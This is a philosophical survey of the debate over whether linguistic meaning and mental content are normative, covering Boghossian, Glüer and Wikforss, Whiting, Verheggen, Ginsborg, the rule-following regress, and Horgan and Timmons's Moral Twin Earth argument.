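Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss locate the gap between the two lines in the word "correct", which in their view has both a normative and a non-normative use. Dictionaries such as Merriam-Webster's list both. To get from the first line to the second, Boghossian would need a further premise, that "correct" is used normatively in the first line. That premise is far from trivial, even if the first line is. Glüer and Wikforss put this objection forcefully in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the normativity of meaning.

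Glüer and Wikforss allow that any classification can have consequences for action once a suitable norm is in force. In their example, which Verheggen quotes, a norm that people ought to kick tables implies that if something is a table, one ought to kick it. But people could tell tables from other things without any such norm. Verheggen replies that the comparison begs the question. Nobody doubts that we can sort furniture without norms, but the two sides disagree about whether we can sort uses of words into correct and incorrect without them.

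In 2009 Whiting argued that "correct" has the same meaning in both kinds of case. Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a wallet to its owner. She also correctly applied "red" to a red object. So she behaved correctly twice. If "correctly" had two unrelated senses, this conclusion would sound odd, like saying that someone who saw a cashier and then walked along the river had visited two banks. But it sounds fine, so if "correctly" is normative in the wallet case, it seems to be normative for "red" as well.

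Liebesman sets out a possible reply, that correctness might be a general property with more specific kinds, as color includes red and blue, and that some of these kinds might be normative while others aren't. Sophie would then have been correct twice without having done her duty twice. One candidate for a non-normative kind is correctness by the standard of old-fashioned grammarians, who say it is incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition. Someone can notice that a sentence violates this standard without thinking that its writer ought to have done anything differently. Whiting denies that ending a sentence this way is incorrect at all. Liebesman sympathizes with readers who feel that nothing could settle the debate. He suggests looking at why philosophers wanted normativity, for example to challenge naturalistic theories, and asking whether correctness conditions can serve those purposes,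 whatever we call them.

Normativists have also drawn on a distinction Gideon Rosen made in 2001. When a pianist plays the notes of the *Moonlight Sonata* in the right order, her performance has a feature that one could describe by listing the notes, without using the word "correct". Calling the performance correct adds the claim that it has the feature that makes performances of that piece correct. Similarly, Anna's statement that a green jacket is green is true, and truth may be the feature that makes statements correct, but to call the statement correct is to say more than that it is true. A normativist who accepts this can grant that the relation between "green" and green things is purely descriptive and still hold that correctness is normative.

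This blocks one quick argument against normativism, that "correct" just means "true" and truth is not normative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it establishes nothing more. The normative and non-normative notions of correctness apply to exactly the same uses of "green", so a theory can classify every use with the non-normative notion alone. A normativist who follows Rosen admits that the basic relation is descriptive, and so has to explain why a theory of meaning needs anything else.

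### Obligations that other reasons can outweigh

Lying is the obvious counterexample to a semantic ought. In Liebesman's version, a supervillain will commit genocide unless a man applies the word "dog" to Fluffy, who is a cat. The man certainly ought to call Fluffy a dog.

Whiting agrees that a parent should call a blue object "red" if that is the only way to save her children's lives. He holds that semantic obligations are defeasible, meaning that they count for something but other considerations can outweigh them. Most obligations are like this. A woman who promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise if a stranger needs a lift to the hospital, but this doesn't show that promises aren't binding.

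A better counterexample would be one in which the semantic obligation has no weight to begin with. Rosen described such a case, and Kaplan quotes it. An adult is playing arithmetic games with a child who is becoming frustrated. To cheer her up, he decides to get the next one wrong, and when she asks for 68 + 57 he splutters that it is 126. He knows that the answer is incorrect. Rosen's view is that, given what the man was trying to do, this was no reason at all against saying it. (This makes Rosen an awkward ally for Whiting. He thinks that correctness is normative, but that it doesn't by itself favor one action over another.)

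Hattiangadi adds that a mere desire is not supposed to cancel a real obligation, however weak. Yet if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether she speaks truly, it is hard to see what remains of her obligation. Whiting answers that she still violates the obligation, though not very seriously. He returns to the weather example, in which a man who wants to stay dry ought to go out only if it isn't raining. If that man stops caring and goes out in the rain, he does nothing incorrect, whereas a man who calls a poor person "rich" because he no longer cares about the truth, and would rather mislead his listener, does do something incorrect.

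Verheggen accepts the contrast but asks what the second man has done wrong. He hasn't chosen the wrong word, since he could not have misled anyone unless he meant rich by "rich". He has said something false, but that was already clear. If he had an obligation not to say it, she thinks the obligation was moral.

Also, someone who fails to meet an outweighed obligation usually still owes something to the person affected. The woman who missed lunch owes her friend an explanation. The man who said "126" doesn't seem to owe the child anything. If he does, the reason is surely that he deceived her, and the same reason would apply if he had used a gesture or a rigged scale.

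### Boghossian's later views

By 2005 Boghossian had come to doubt the argument that other philosophers took from him. In *Is Meaning Normative?*, he considers someone who means addition by "+" but wants to mislead her audience. Asked for 68 + 57, it seems she should give some number other than 125. If she wants to tell the truth, she should say "125", but this ought is hypothetical, and he calls hypothetical normativity uninteresting because every fact is normative in that sense. His test for the interesting kind is that a word expresses a normative notion only if understanding it requires understanding that its application implies an "ought" or a "may". He sees no clear reason to think that "true" passes this test, and "correct", as philosophers apply it to assertions, may just mean "true".

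He still thought, as he had in 1989, that it is difficult to say in terms of dispositions what a word applies to. But he now found it "misleading at best" to call this difficulty a problem about normativity. He was less definite about thought. He held that belief aims at truth in a way that assertion does not, but left unresolved whether the contents of thoughts are themselves normative.

Seventeen years later, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian partly returned to his earlier view. He compares using a word with dancing a dance or folding a folding bicycle. People adopt a standard they had no obligation to adopt, and their performances are then correct or incorrect by that standard. He now counts this as a kind of normativity, which he calls evaluative to distinguish it from the prescriptive kind that implies an ought. For example, something is wrong with a false belief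 even if the evidence was so misleading that the person ought to have held it. One can therefore be a normativist about correctness and still agree with Hattiangadi that no ought follows from it.

Boghossian doubts that evaluative normativity gives Kripke much of an argument. A dispositionalist already has to account for error by appealing to what a person would say in ideal conditions, and can try to explain correctness as agreement with those responses. It may be impossible to specify the conditions without mentioning meaning, but the dispositionalist already faced that difficulty in accounting for error. Boghossian is more troubled by Kripke's point about justification, that understanding a word gives a speaker a reason to use it, while a mere tendency to use it does not. He thinks philosophers have confused this problem with the one about normativity. Perception also justifies beliefs,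 but nobody needs a normative concept to understand what it is for something to look a certain way.

### Hypothetical oughts that belong to meaning

Verheggen takes a position between the two camps. She agrees with Hattiangadi that all semantic oughts are hypothetical. She finds it hard to believe that many people ever thought otherwise, since Kripke could surely imagine someone answering "325" to cheat a trusting grandmother who is bad at arithmetic. But she denies that hypothetical oughts are as incidental to meaning as they are to rain.

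A speaker who means rain by "rain" can't ignore what the word applies to, because she has to take that into account whenever she says something with it. If she wants to inform people, she should say "rain" when it is raining, and if she wants to deceive them, she should say it when it isn't. Verheggen argues that if no ought of this kind held for her, whatever she wanted, she wouldn't mean rain by "rain". The hypothetical oughts are therefore part of what it is for the word to mean what it does. Rain itself doesn't depend on oughts in this way, since it goes on raining even when people who don't mind getting wet ignore it.

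The Stanford Encyclopedia questions the contrast. Someone may not care whether what she says is correct, as long as it means something, and it isn't obvious that the correctness condition guides her at all. One might also reply that Verheggen has already assumed an aim, since she is talking about people who intend to say something meaningful, and rain likewise matters to everyone who intends to stay dry.

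Verheggen's last step is harder to dismiss. If the difference between rain and sunshine never had any bearing on how a woman should use "rain", for any purpose she might have, it would be strange to say that she means rain by it. But an anti-normativist could accept this, because it doesn't imply that she ought to do anything regardless of her purposes. It also doesn't count specially against dispositionalism. Verheggen herself thinks that these hypothetical oughts pose no additional threat to naturalistic theories, which in her view already fail because they cannot account for correctness conditions.

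Kripke said at the 2021 seminar in New York that he had only hypothetical prescriptions in mind, which puts him closer to Verheggen than to Whiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the remark on the authority of Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who were both present. They list Verheggen, in work from 2000 to 2025, among the commentators who had resisted the categorical reading. Kripke's conditional wording in 1982 also supports her. When Boghossian quoted the sentence in 2005, and again in his later paper, he left out the clause about intending to accord with one's past meaning, and without it Kripke seems to be asserting an unconditional ought. *Going on as one ought* argues that the standard debate misreads Kripke more deeply, because the normativity he had in mind was never a matter of truth or warrant.

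None of this refutes the categorical claim, which Whiting defends and which may be worth discussing even if Kripke didn't make it. But anyone who uses it against dispositionalism can no longer rely on Kripke's authority.

### Recent defenses and the burden of proof

Some normativists no longer hold that the relevant kind of correctness is truth. Whiting's 2016 paper describes the sort of case they have in mind. Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat, and calls it a "vixen". What he says is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox, and also calls it a "vixen". What she says is false, but her grasp of English seems fine. Millar and Indrek Reiland hold that semantic norms concern mistakes like Mike's, in which a speaker fails to use a word in accordance with its meaning. In *Linguistic Mistakes*, Reiland argues that there are clear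 cases of such mistakes.

On this account Bekki's false statement breaks no semantic rule, which is an advantage over the norm of truth. But the account still doesn't show that speakers ought to use words correctly. A man who says "arcane" when he means ancient will confuse people, and he ought to stop if he wants them to understand him, but that ought is also hypothetical. Or perhaps, if he always uses the word this way, "arcane" means ancient when he says it, and he has made no mistake.

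Whiting (2024), in *Semantic Normativity, Properly So Called*, argues that these alternatives are either unmotivated or compatible with his own view. He says that if there are norms of truth that hold because of what words mean, there will be further norms that mention what speakers believe, know and intend, and the norms of truth will explain them. This may be a good reply to Millar and Reiland, but it applies only if there are such norms of truth, which the anti-normativist doubts.

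Reiland's *Rules of use* revives the idea that a word has a meaning because a rule governs its use, much as rules govern the moves in a game. Reiland's *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* (2025) contrasts this with David Lewis's now standard view that meaning depends on conventional regularities in what speakers do. If Reiland is right, nobody needs to derive an ought from a correctness condition, because the rules come first. But a theory of what makes words meaningful can't serve as a neutral test for other theories, and dispositionalists will reject it along with its rules. Against such views, Verheggen argues that the skeptic can reinterpret a rule as he reinterpreted the plus sign, and that if the rule already has a definite content, we have to ask where that content came from.

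Kaplan suggests that both sides have been looking for the wrong kind of norm. He borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart between laws that impose duties and laws that confer powers. A law that authorizes a governor to pardon criminals doesn't specify whom she must pardon, and she can't break it by pardoning everyone or no one. If semantic norms similarly confer authority, there are no semantic duties for a liar to violate. Kaplan thinks this version of normativism escapes the objections from lying and from assertion, but he adds that he has not argued that it is true.

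Anti-normativists have meanwhile extended their case. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020) considers the proposal that semantic norms are for assessing what people say, not for guiding them. It replies that normativists have no plausible account of what makes such assessment appropriate, apart from the attitudes of the people involved. De Souza Filho (2025), in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning*, argues that meaning doesn't prescribe anything, and concludes that the argument from normativity doesn't threaten naturalistic theories. Derek Baker constructs thought experiments about the word "meaning" similar to those that have persuaded many philosophers that moral words are normative, and finds that they don't produce similar intuitions.

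The Stanford Encyclopedia reports little consensus, but the normativist bears more of the burden of proof, because both sides accept that words have correctness conditions and only the normativist adds an obligation. Whiting has shifted part of that burden by defending "correct" as a normative word, and Verheggen thinks the anti-normativists now have to answer him on that point. She adds that even if he is right about the word, it doesn't follow that anyone has a categorical obligation to use words correctly.

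To establish such an obligation, a normativist would need a case in which a speaker says something false that she ought not to have said, even though no moral duty, practical aim or rule about assertion counts against it. Whiting suggested in 2009 that it is "not obviously senseless" to criticize a speaker who misapplies a word on a whim. Verheggen responds with the example of someone who points at a magnificent English lawn and says "This grass is red", meaning red by "red", just because she feels like it. Her statement is false, but Verheggen can't see why anyone should criticize her on semantic grounds. Even if such criticism makes sense, that is far from showing that the speaker had an obligation.

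## Whether the contents of thoughts are normative

Someone who can see that a lawn is green can say "This grass is red" on a whim, but she can't believe on a whim that it is red. Partly for this reason, many philosophers who doubt that words put anyone under an obligation have looked for the obligation in thought instead.

Suppose one man in the town thinks that overcharging a traveler is unfair but says "not unfair" to keep the peace with his neighbors. He is insincere, but he isn't mistaken about fairness. His neighbor sincerely believes that it isn't unfair. If the concept the neighbor is using is that of unfairness, he is mistaken, even if he never voices the belief.

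The content of a belief is what the person believes, such as that the jacket is green. Other states of mind can have the same content. Anna can hope that the jacket is green or wonder whether it is. Content normativists hold that a state can have a content only if some norm applies to it. They can't easily base this on the misuse of concepts, because concepts leave less room for misuse than words do. A man who says "arcane" when he means ancient has perhaps misused an English word. But if he reasons in every way as though he were thinking about ancient things, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it seems to follow that he has the concept ancient, not that he is misusing the concept arcane. So most content normativists start from the connection between belief and truth.

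### Boghossian's argument from belief

Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, gave the best-known version of this argument. He had already concluded that the claim about words has "no plausibility whatever", because someone who knowingly asserts a falsehood is still making an assertion. Belief is different, he argued, since a person ought to believe only what is true whether or not she wants to. His argument for the normativity of content runs roughly as follows:

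1. Nobody understands what it is to believe something without understanding that one ought to believe it only if it is true.
2. We understand what a content is only through understanding the part that contents play in belief.
3. So nobody understands what a content is without relying on a normative notion, and in that sense content is normative.

Boghossian arrived at the first premise through an objection from Allan Gibbard about George Mallory, who disappeared on Everest in 1924. It is correct to believe that Mallory reached the summit if and only if he did. If "correct" meant that one ought to believe it, then "Mallory reached the summit" would be equivalent, by meaning alone, to a statement about what people ought to believe. Every fact, including this one about mountaineering, would then be normative.

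Boghossian replied that the equivalence fails in one direction, because nobody ought to believe every truth. But it still seems that if Mallory reached the summit, one may believe that he did, and a permission is as normative as an obligation. Boghossian therefore proposed a stricter test, on which a claim is normative only if understanding it requires grasping its normative consequences. People can understand a claim without grasping everything that follows from it. A child who has never heard of grass can understand "snow is white", even though it implies "snow is white or grass is green". Similarly, someone with no notion of obligation or permission can understand that Mallory reached the summit. But in Boghossian's view, that person could not understand that a man called Ebenezer believes Mallory reached the summit, because that requires seeing that Ebenezer ought to believe it only if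 it is true.

Anti-normativists reject this premise. They agree that every belief has a content that is true or false, but they think any ought comes from elsewhere, such as our need for true beliefs to get what we want. Some philosophers add that practical and moral reasons also bear on what to believe. A patient might be more likely to recover if she believes she will, and if that benefit can outweigh her evidence, truth is not the only standard for belief.

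The second premise is needed because the ought seems to belong to belief and not to content. If Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next president, his desire will be satisfied if and only if Gore wins, but it doesn't follow that he ought or ought not to have that desire. If he is only considering the thought, there is even less for a norm to apply to, and Boghossian says of such idle thoughts that "you can do what you want with them".

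Boghossian tried to show that we understand these other states through belief. A man can want it to snow only if he believes that it isn't snowing or is unsure whether it is. We can imagine a creature with beliefs and no desires, but hardly the reverse. So the concept of desire seems to depend on the concept of belief, and the same goes for being glad or angry that something happened. He wasn't sure whether this also holds for merely entertaining a thought, so he left the whole question open.

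The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire before that of belief. This counts against Boghossian only if the children's early concept of desire is the same as ours. A more basic difficulty is that one concept can depend on another without taking over its norms. Nobody can understand what an ex-soldier is without understanding what a soldier is, yet soldiers have to obey orders and ex-soldiers don't. Even if we understand desires and idle thoughts only through belief, it doesn't follow that their contents put anyone under an obligation. Jeff Speaks has suggested that if belief is normative, that alone can explain why content seemed normative.

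Boghossian also found it ironic that defenders of Fred Dretske's and Jerry Fodor's naturalistic theories of meaning have more reason than most to grant the second premise. These theories try to explain what a mental symbol means by what would lead a person, in ideal conditions, to accept a sentence containing it. Accepting a sentence is believing it, so the theories explain content through belief. But their defenders can grant the premise without accepting the conclusion, because they usually give a non-normative account of belief as well.

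### Whether a truth norm can guide belief

Glüer and Wikforss replied to Boghossian and other normativists in "Against Content Normativity" (2009). They distinguished between norms that follow from content and norms that determine it. Boghossian's argument concerns an ought that follows from a belief's content, just as people ought to keep arsenic away from children because of what arsenic is, though that rule doesn't make anything arsenic. Other normativists, such as Robert Brandom, make the more ambitious claim that thoughts have their contents because of the norms that govern them, much as a piece of wood is a bishop because of the rules of chess.

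Glüer and Wikforss argue that nobody could use the truth norm to form a belief. Suppose Anna accepts that she ought to believe that the jacket is green if and only if it is green, and wants to comply. She has to find out whether the jacket is green. But once she has concluded that it is, she already believes it, and she can only use the norm to endorse that belief. If she had wrongly concluded that the jacket was blue, then as far as she could tell, that belief would have complied with the norm too. They conclude, in a sentence quoted in Steglich-Petersen's *The No Guidance Argument*, that all Anna gets from the norm is that "if she believes that p, she ought to believe that p". The rule "take an umbrella if and only if it is raining" doesn't have this defect, because someone can find out that it is raining without already having picked up an umbrella.

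Steglich-Petersen agrees with Glüer and Wikforss that belief isn't essentially normative, but thinks this argument fails. He imagines a father who follows a different norm, to believe whatever it would be pleasant to believe. The father would decide whether his son had passed an exam by asking which result would please him more. If he followed the truth norm instead, he would look up the result and might end up with a different belief. So accepting the truth norm can change what people believe, even if it doesn't help them find out what is true. Glüer and Wikforss answered that this stretches the notion of guidance too far.

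Steglich-Petersen seems right that a norm can guide someone by directing her attention to the relevant question. That is enough for his purposes, but the normativist needs more. If being guided by the truth norm is part of what makes a state a belief, then every belief must involve such guidance, even a pedestrian's belief that a car is coming, which she forms without considering what sort of question to ask.

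The normativist can also say that the truth norm guides us indirectly. Boghossian held that more usable norms derive from the truth norm, such as the norm that one ought to believe what the evidence supports. Anna can notice that the lamp is yellow before she decides what color the jacket is. But this reply assumes that people can follow norms of evidence in forming their beliefs, and Glüer and Wikforss have a second argument that applies to those norms too.

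### The regress

People who walk down a corridor put one foot in front of the other, but they aren't following a rule that requires it. Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, uses this example to introduce the distinction on which the argument rests. To follow a rule, in Glüer and Wikforss's view, a person must do more than act in accordance with it. The rule has to figure in her motivation, at least implicitly. If Anna's belief about the jacket is to be guided by a rule R, something like this must be true of her:

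1. She wants to believe what accords with R.
2. She believes that believing the jacket to be green accords with R.
3. So she is motivated to believe that the jacket is green.

Line 2 describes another belief. If R guides all beliefs, Anna must have been motivated to form this one too, which requires a further belief that holding it accords with R. That belief requires another, and so on, so Anna would have to form infinitely many beliefs before she could form one about the jacket.

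The trouble is worse for someone who thinks that rules determine content. On that view, Anna's desire and belief in the first two lines have contents only because she follows rules. But to follow a rule she must already have states with contents, so she could never have a first thought.

One could stop the regress by dropping the requirement that the rule motivate Anna. But then it is unclear how she differs from a person walking down a corridor, whose steps merely happen to fit a rule. W. V. Quine warned in 1935 that a linguistic rule only implicit in behavior may turn out to be "an idle label". Glüer and Wikforss therefore call the choice a dilemma of regress and idleness, though *Rules Regresses* argues that the situation is slightly more complicated.

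Boghossian has described a similar regress for rules that people undoubtedly follow. Suppose a woman's rule is to answer every email as soon as she receives it. When a message arrives, she seems to have to infer from the rule that she should answer this one. But inferring seems to involve following a rule of logic, and she would need another inference to apply that rule. People do follow rules like the one about email, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Glüer and Wikforss reject the one about inference, which they don't think has to be guided by a rule. The example doesn't refute their own argument, but it shows how easy it is to describe rule-following in a way that makes it impossible.

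### Rules that nobody consults

Some normativists reply that a norm can apply to a thought without guiding anyone. A speed limit is in force even for a driver who has never heard of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ulf Hlobil and Eric Tracy defend the view that the rules governing thought are in force in a similar way. Benjamin Jarvis compares a belief to a map, which ought to represent the terrain correctly because that is what it is for. This "ought" applies to the map, so the fact that a map can't be guided by it is no objection.

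The reply protects the claim that norms follow from content, but it is less helpful to those who think that norms determine content. A speed limit is in force because legislators voted for it and officials recognize it, and a map has a purpose because somebody drew it. These people already have thoughts, so a rule that explains how there can be thoughts at all would have to be in force for some other reason. Natural selection might provide one, since it gives organs functions that nobody intended. But a heart that fails to pump blood is defective without having violated an obligation, so it is doubtful that functions provide the oughts that normativists want.

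Another reply draws on a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, "I follow the rule blindly." Boghossian, like Glüer and Wikforss, takes blind rule-following to involve no intention to conform to the rule. Swindlehurst, following John McDowell and Alexander Miller, thinks "blind" means without interpretation. A hiker who comes to a signpost turns the way it points because she has been trained to. She intends to follow the sign, but she doesn't consult a second rule about how to read it. Anna might likewise accept R and then, because of her training, form the belief in line 2. She needs no further belief to justify it, so the regress doesn't start.

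This is a plausible description of hikers. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland finds a similar proposal of Miller's unsatisfactory, because someone who moves from a rule and a fact to a conclusion seems to take them to support it, and a trained transition doesn't capture this. Swindlehurst is defending the view that belief is essentially guided by norms, and on his account accepting R is still a state with a content. A normativist who wanted R to explain how states come to have contents would therefore also have to explain how this state gets its content.

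### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) avoids the regress by starting with a kind of normativity that doesn't depend on rules. For example, a child who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says "10" and takes this to be appropriate after what came before, although she couldn't state the rule "add two" and may not even have the concept of adding. A parrot that had learned to make the same sounds would not take them to be appropriate. Ginsborg calls the child's attitude primitive because it doesn't rest on a prior grasp of a rule or a meaning.

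Ginsborg's account of meaning combines this attitude with dispositionalism. On this account, Anna means green by "green" if she is disposed to say "green" in response to green things and to take those responses to be appropriate. The disposition to respond determines what the word means, and the attitude distinguishes using the word with understanding from merely making a noise. Ginsborg suggests that the account extends to concepts.

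Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that Ginsborg has no adequate answer to the finitude objection and is wrong to deny that speakers' understanding of a word guides their use of it. He also doubts that anyone can take a use of a word to be appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning. Other critics apply Kripke's skeptical argument to the attitude of taking a use to be appropriate. Perhaps the child takes "10" to be "quorrect", meaning correct until some date and not afterwards, rather than correct. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness is a special case to which the argument doesn't apply, but as Reiland says, she needs to explain why.

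Reiland adds that the account doesn't fit language very well, because people can misuse words on purpose. A woman who thinks she sees a table may call it an artwork to deceive someone. She isn't exercising any disposition to say "artwork" in response to artworks, and she doesn't consider her response appropriate, but she is still using the word with its usual meaning. Reiland concludes that Ginsborg's view is best understood as being about conceptual thought, where nobody can misapply a concept on purpose.

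Even there it has difficulty with shared errors. Ginsborg can say that a person makes a mistake when she does something that she isn't disposed to do and wouldn't regard as appropriate, such as giving the wrong answer when distracted. But the townspeople are disposed to judge that overcharging a traveler is not unfair, and to regard that judgment as appropriate. By her account, then, it seems that their concept is unfair-to-insiders and that they have made no mistake, so adding a normative attitude to dispositionalism doesn't solve the error problem.

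### The error problem without oughts

If the anti-normativists are right about both words and thoughts, Kripke's normativity objection to dispositionalism fails, and dispositionalists no longer have to explain how a mere tendency could create an obligation.

Reiland argues that a dispositionalist about content can also ignore Kripke's related demand that meaning should guide a speaker and make her use of a word rational from her own point of view. This demand is reasonable for speech, which is normally intentional. But an intentional action already involves states with contents, so having a content can't always be a matter of acting intentionally. Reiland still thinks the finitude and error problems apply to theories of content.

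The error problem remains, because it depends only on the distinction between correct and incorrect uses, which both sides accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "extensionality condition" for the requirement that a theory of meaning get this distinction right.

Suppose the townspeople's concept is the concept of unfairness, and that it applies to overcharging a traveler. Then their verdict that the act is not unfair is mistaken, and a theory that derives the concept's extension from their dispositions gets the extension wrong. This argument has no premise about what the townspeople ought to think or say. Similarly, a man who believes that Bristol is in Wales has a false belief, whether or not he had a duty to get it right. Shopkeepers ought not to treat travelers unfairly, but that is a moral obligation about what they charge.

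A normativist might respond that content is normative, and that this is why dispositional theories keep assigning the wrong extensions. That would explain their failure, but we can see that they fail without accepting this explanation.

Reiland describes a more careful version of dispositionalism that Jared Warren proposed in 2020. On this version, the only dispositions that count are those that appear in the great majority of normal situations and persist when the person rechecks her answer. This deals with the man who took a cow for a horse on a dark night, because a second look in daylight would change his mind. But the townspeople could reconsider the traveler's case repeatedly and reach the same verdict, so the proposal doesn't deal with their case. Warren could say that a situation isn't normal when indifference to outsiders interferes with people's judgment, but he would then have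 to explain why the indifference counts as interference rather than as part of how their concept works. Andrea Guardo objects more generally that even if a dispositionalist could exclude exactly the dispositions we think of as mistaken, she would still have to explain why the remaining ones determine the content.

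## What is special about moral concepts

The finitude and error problems arise for "green" and "+" as much as for "wrong" and "unfair". But moral words, unlike color words, have implications for what people should do. If an act is wrong, people ought not to do it. This moral ought is easy to confuse with the disputed semantic ought, because both seem to come with the word "wrong".

### Two oughts

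Suppose a shopkeeper overcharges a traveler and admits that it was unfair. She has done something she ought not to have done but described it correctly. Another shopkeeper charges the traveler the marked price but says, out of false modesty, that this was unfair. He has treated the traveler as he should, but what he said is false. If there is a semantic ought, he has broken it and she hasn't, but only she has broken the moral ought about how to treat customers.

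Semantic and moral oughts also depend on different facts. If English speakers began to use "unfair" for purple things, a semantic ought would change with the word's meaning, but shopkeepers, including those who speak no English, would still be obliged not to overcharge travelers.

An anti-normativist about meaning can accept the moral ought. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, count it as a platitude that if an action is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to perform it. If someone sincerely denied this, we would wonder whether she meant wrong by "wrong". So "wrong" probably passes Boghossian's test for a normative notion, since nobody can understand it without seeing that this "ought" follows. But it passes because it is about obligation, not simply because it has a meaning. Normativists about meaning make a claim about every meaningful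 word, including "green" and "Tuesday", and Hattiangadi and others can reject that claim without denying that some words are about obligations.

A disposition to call acts wrong doesn't oblige anyone to avoid them, but this doesn't make Kripke's normativity objection succeed for moral words in particular. A theory of why "wrong" stands for wrongness doesn't have to explain how wrongness creates obligations, just as a theory of why "poison" stands for poison doesn't have to explain how poisons kill. Whether natural facts can create obligations is a further question, which a dispositionalist about meaning can leave to moral philosophers.

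The moral ought may still bear indirectly on what "wrong" means. People who call an act wrong are usually disposed to avoid it, to object when others do it and to blame those who don't stop. These dispositions might matter more to the word's meaning than the disposition to apply it to particular acts. Horgan and Timmons's best-known thought experiment gives this idea some support.

### Moral Twin Earth

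In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is a different compound, XYZ. Many philosophers agree with Putnam that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because each community's word refers to the stuff it has been dealing with. If a visitor from Earth points at a river there and says "That isn't water", and a local replies "Yes, it is", they are both right.

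Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that moral words refer in a similar way. On his theory, a word refers to a property if, roughly, causal connections between the two tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Horgan and Timmons say that such a property causally regulates the use of the word. David Brink had suggested that goodness consists in what helps human beings survive and flourish. If that is what regulates our use of "good", then "good" refers to it, even if nobody can define the word. The theory appealed to moral realists, who believe in moral facts that are largely independent of human attitudes. It meant that people with very different moral views could be talking about the same thing, just as rival physicists can both be talking about electrons.

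Horgan and Timmons's reply was another planet, Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "wrong" is one that a consequentialist theory describes, so that it depends only on an act's results. On Moral Twin Earth, the regulating property belongs to a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. The inhabitants are otherwise much like us, with similar institutions, and they use "wrong" to criticize one another and to decide what to do. In the 1996 version, which replaces the twins with Martians, the two groups would keep their different theories even after ideal reflection. The argument then runs as follows:

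1. If causal regulation fixes reference, "wrong" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. A visitor from Earth who says that it isn't wrong to kill one person to save five, and a local who says that it is, could then both be speaking the truth, like the two people at the river.
3. But the visitor and the local disagree.
4. So causal regulation doesn't fix what "wrong" refers to.

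In support of the third line, Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine the two groups meeting, learning each other's languages and starting to trade. The groups would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call a theory that denies this chauvinistic, because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of the words. They also cite a real case, Putnam's account of his deep disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, about whether governments may spend money on welfare. More reflection seems unlikely to have brought the two men to agree. If different properties governed their uses of "wrong", the causal theory implies that they were talking past each other, which is hard to believe.

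The argument matters for verdicts in general because it separates what people call wrong from what "wrong" refers to. If the word stands for the same property on both planets, and that property has a definite extension, then the inhabitants of at least one planet misapply the word to many acts, and they could fail to discover this however hard they thought. Large shared errors are therefore possible, and no selection from a community's dispositions to apply the word is guaranteed to yield its extension.

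This conclusion follows only if moral judgments state facts, a view Horgan and Timmons did not mean to defend. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) treats their argument as a defense of noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes or commitments and don't describe anything. A noncognitivist can say that people on the two planets disagree in the way two passengers do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut, even if neither is mistaken about any fact. The paper concludes that the argument is mistaken, but considers it a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that moral judgments state facts and that moral words have no analytic definitions.

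### Replies to the argument

Some realists answer that the case is underdescribed. When people first hear the story, they may imagine that the two planets could learn from each other, in which case the same property might regulate both uses of "wrong". Once they realize that no evidence or argument would ever move either side, it is less obvious that the two sides are discussing the same question. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend those intuitions against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In the 1996 paper they had compared such intuitions with a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical, which is fallible but often very good evidence about her language. The comparison is fair for ordinary disagreements but weaker for this one, because speakers hear grammatical sentences every day and have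 never met people who would still disagree with them after ideal reflection.

Another reply is that people on the two planets do disagree but need not mean the same thing by "wrong". Two members of a town council may know exactly what chess involves and still argue about whether it is a sport, because sports clubs get a grant. Perhaps each uses "sport" in a slightly different sense, and their real dispute is about which sense the council should adopt. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation. If the dispute about "wrong" were of this kind, we could not infer from it that the word has the same reference on both planets, or that people on either planet are mistaken.

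But the councillors can stop using the word and ask whether the chess club should get the money. If the visitor and the local agree to stop saying "wrong" and ask instead whether anyone may kill one person to save five, they still seem to be having the same argument. This makes the reply less convincing for "wrong" than for most other words.

Realists can also keep their moral facts and look for a different theory of reference. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the objection is that causal theories don't work for moral words, even though they are plausible for proper names and words like "gold". Horgan and Timmons consider one alternative, on which the platitudes about wrongness fix what the word "wrong" refers to. Since people on both planets accept that they ought not to do what is wrong, the word would then mean the same thing on both. But uncontroversial platitudes don't single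 out one property, since consequentialists and deontologists agree about them.

The intuition is also firmer for some words than for others. Tiefensee (2023), in *Through thick and thin*, imagines two communities, one of which applies "fish" only to cold-blooded animals with gills while the other includes whales. They seem to mean different things by "fish", although they differ over only a few animals. Communities could differ much more in how they use "morally right" and still seem to mean the same thing by it. "Courageous" is closer to "fish". If one community uses it for people who stand up to bullies on behalf of strangers, and another for people who stick by their families at any cost, the first seems to be talking about bravery and the second about loyalty. Philosophers call words like "courageous" thick, because they seem to describe as well as evaluate, and words like "right" thin.

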